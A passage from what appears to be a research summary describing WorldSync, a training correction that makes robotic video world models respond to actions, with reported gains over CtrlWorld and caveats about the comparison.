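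The main exception is *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, which also proposes a correction called WorldSync. WorldSync trains a video model on simulated outcomes of expert and non-expert actions, and on a few real demonstrations. Some training uses pairs of trajectories that start from the same image but take different actions. The difference between the model's two predictions has to match the difference between the two true outcomes, so the model can't do well by ignoring the action.

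Training on the broader range of actions, without any penalty for broken videos, cut the error in the gripper's path by 21% to 47% in five existing models. Policies improved with WorldSync had higher success rates, both in simulation and across four real-robot tasks, than policies improved with CtrlWorld, an existing model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations.

The two models started from different video generators, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the correction. The correct outcomes came from a physics simulator, so this is evidence for retraining on true outcomes, not on people's judgements of realism.
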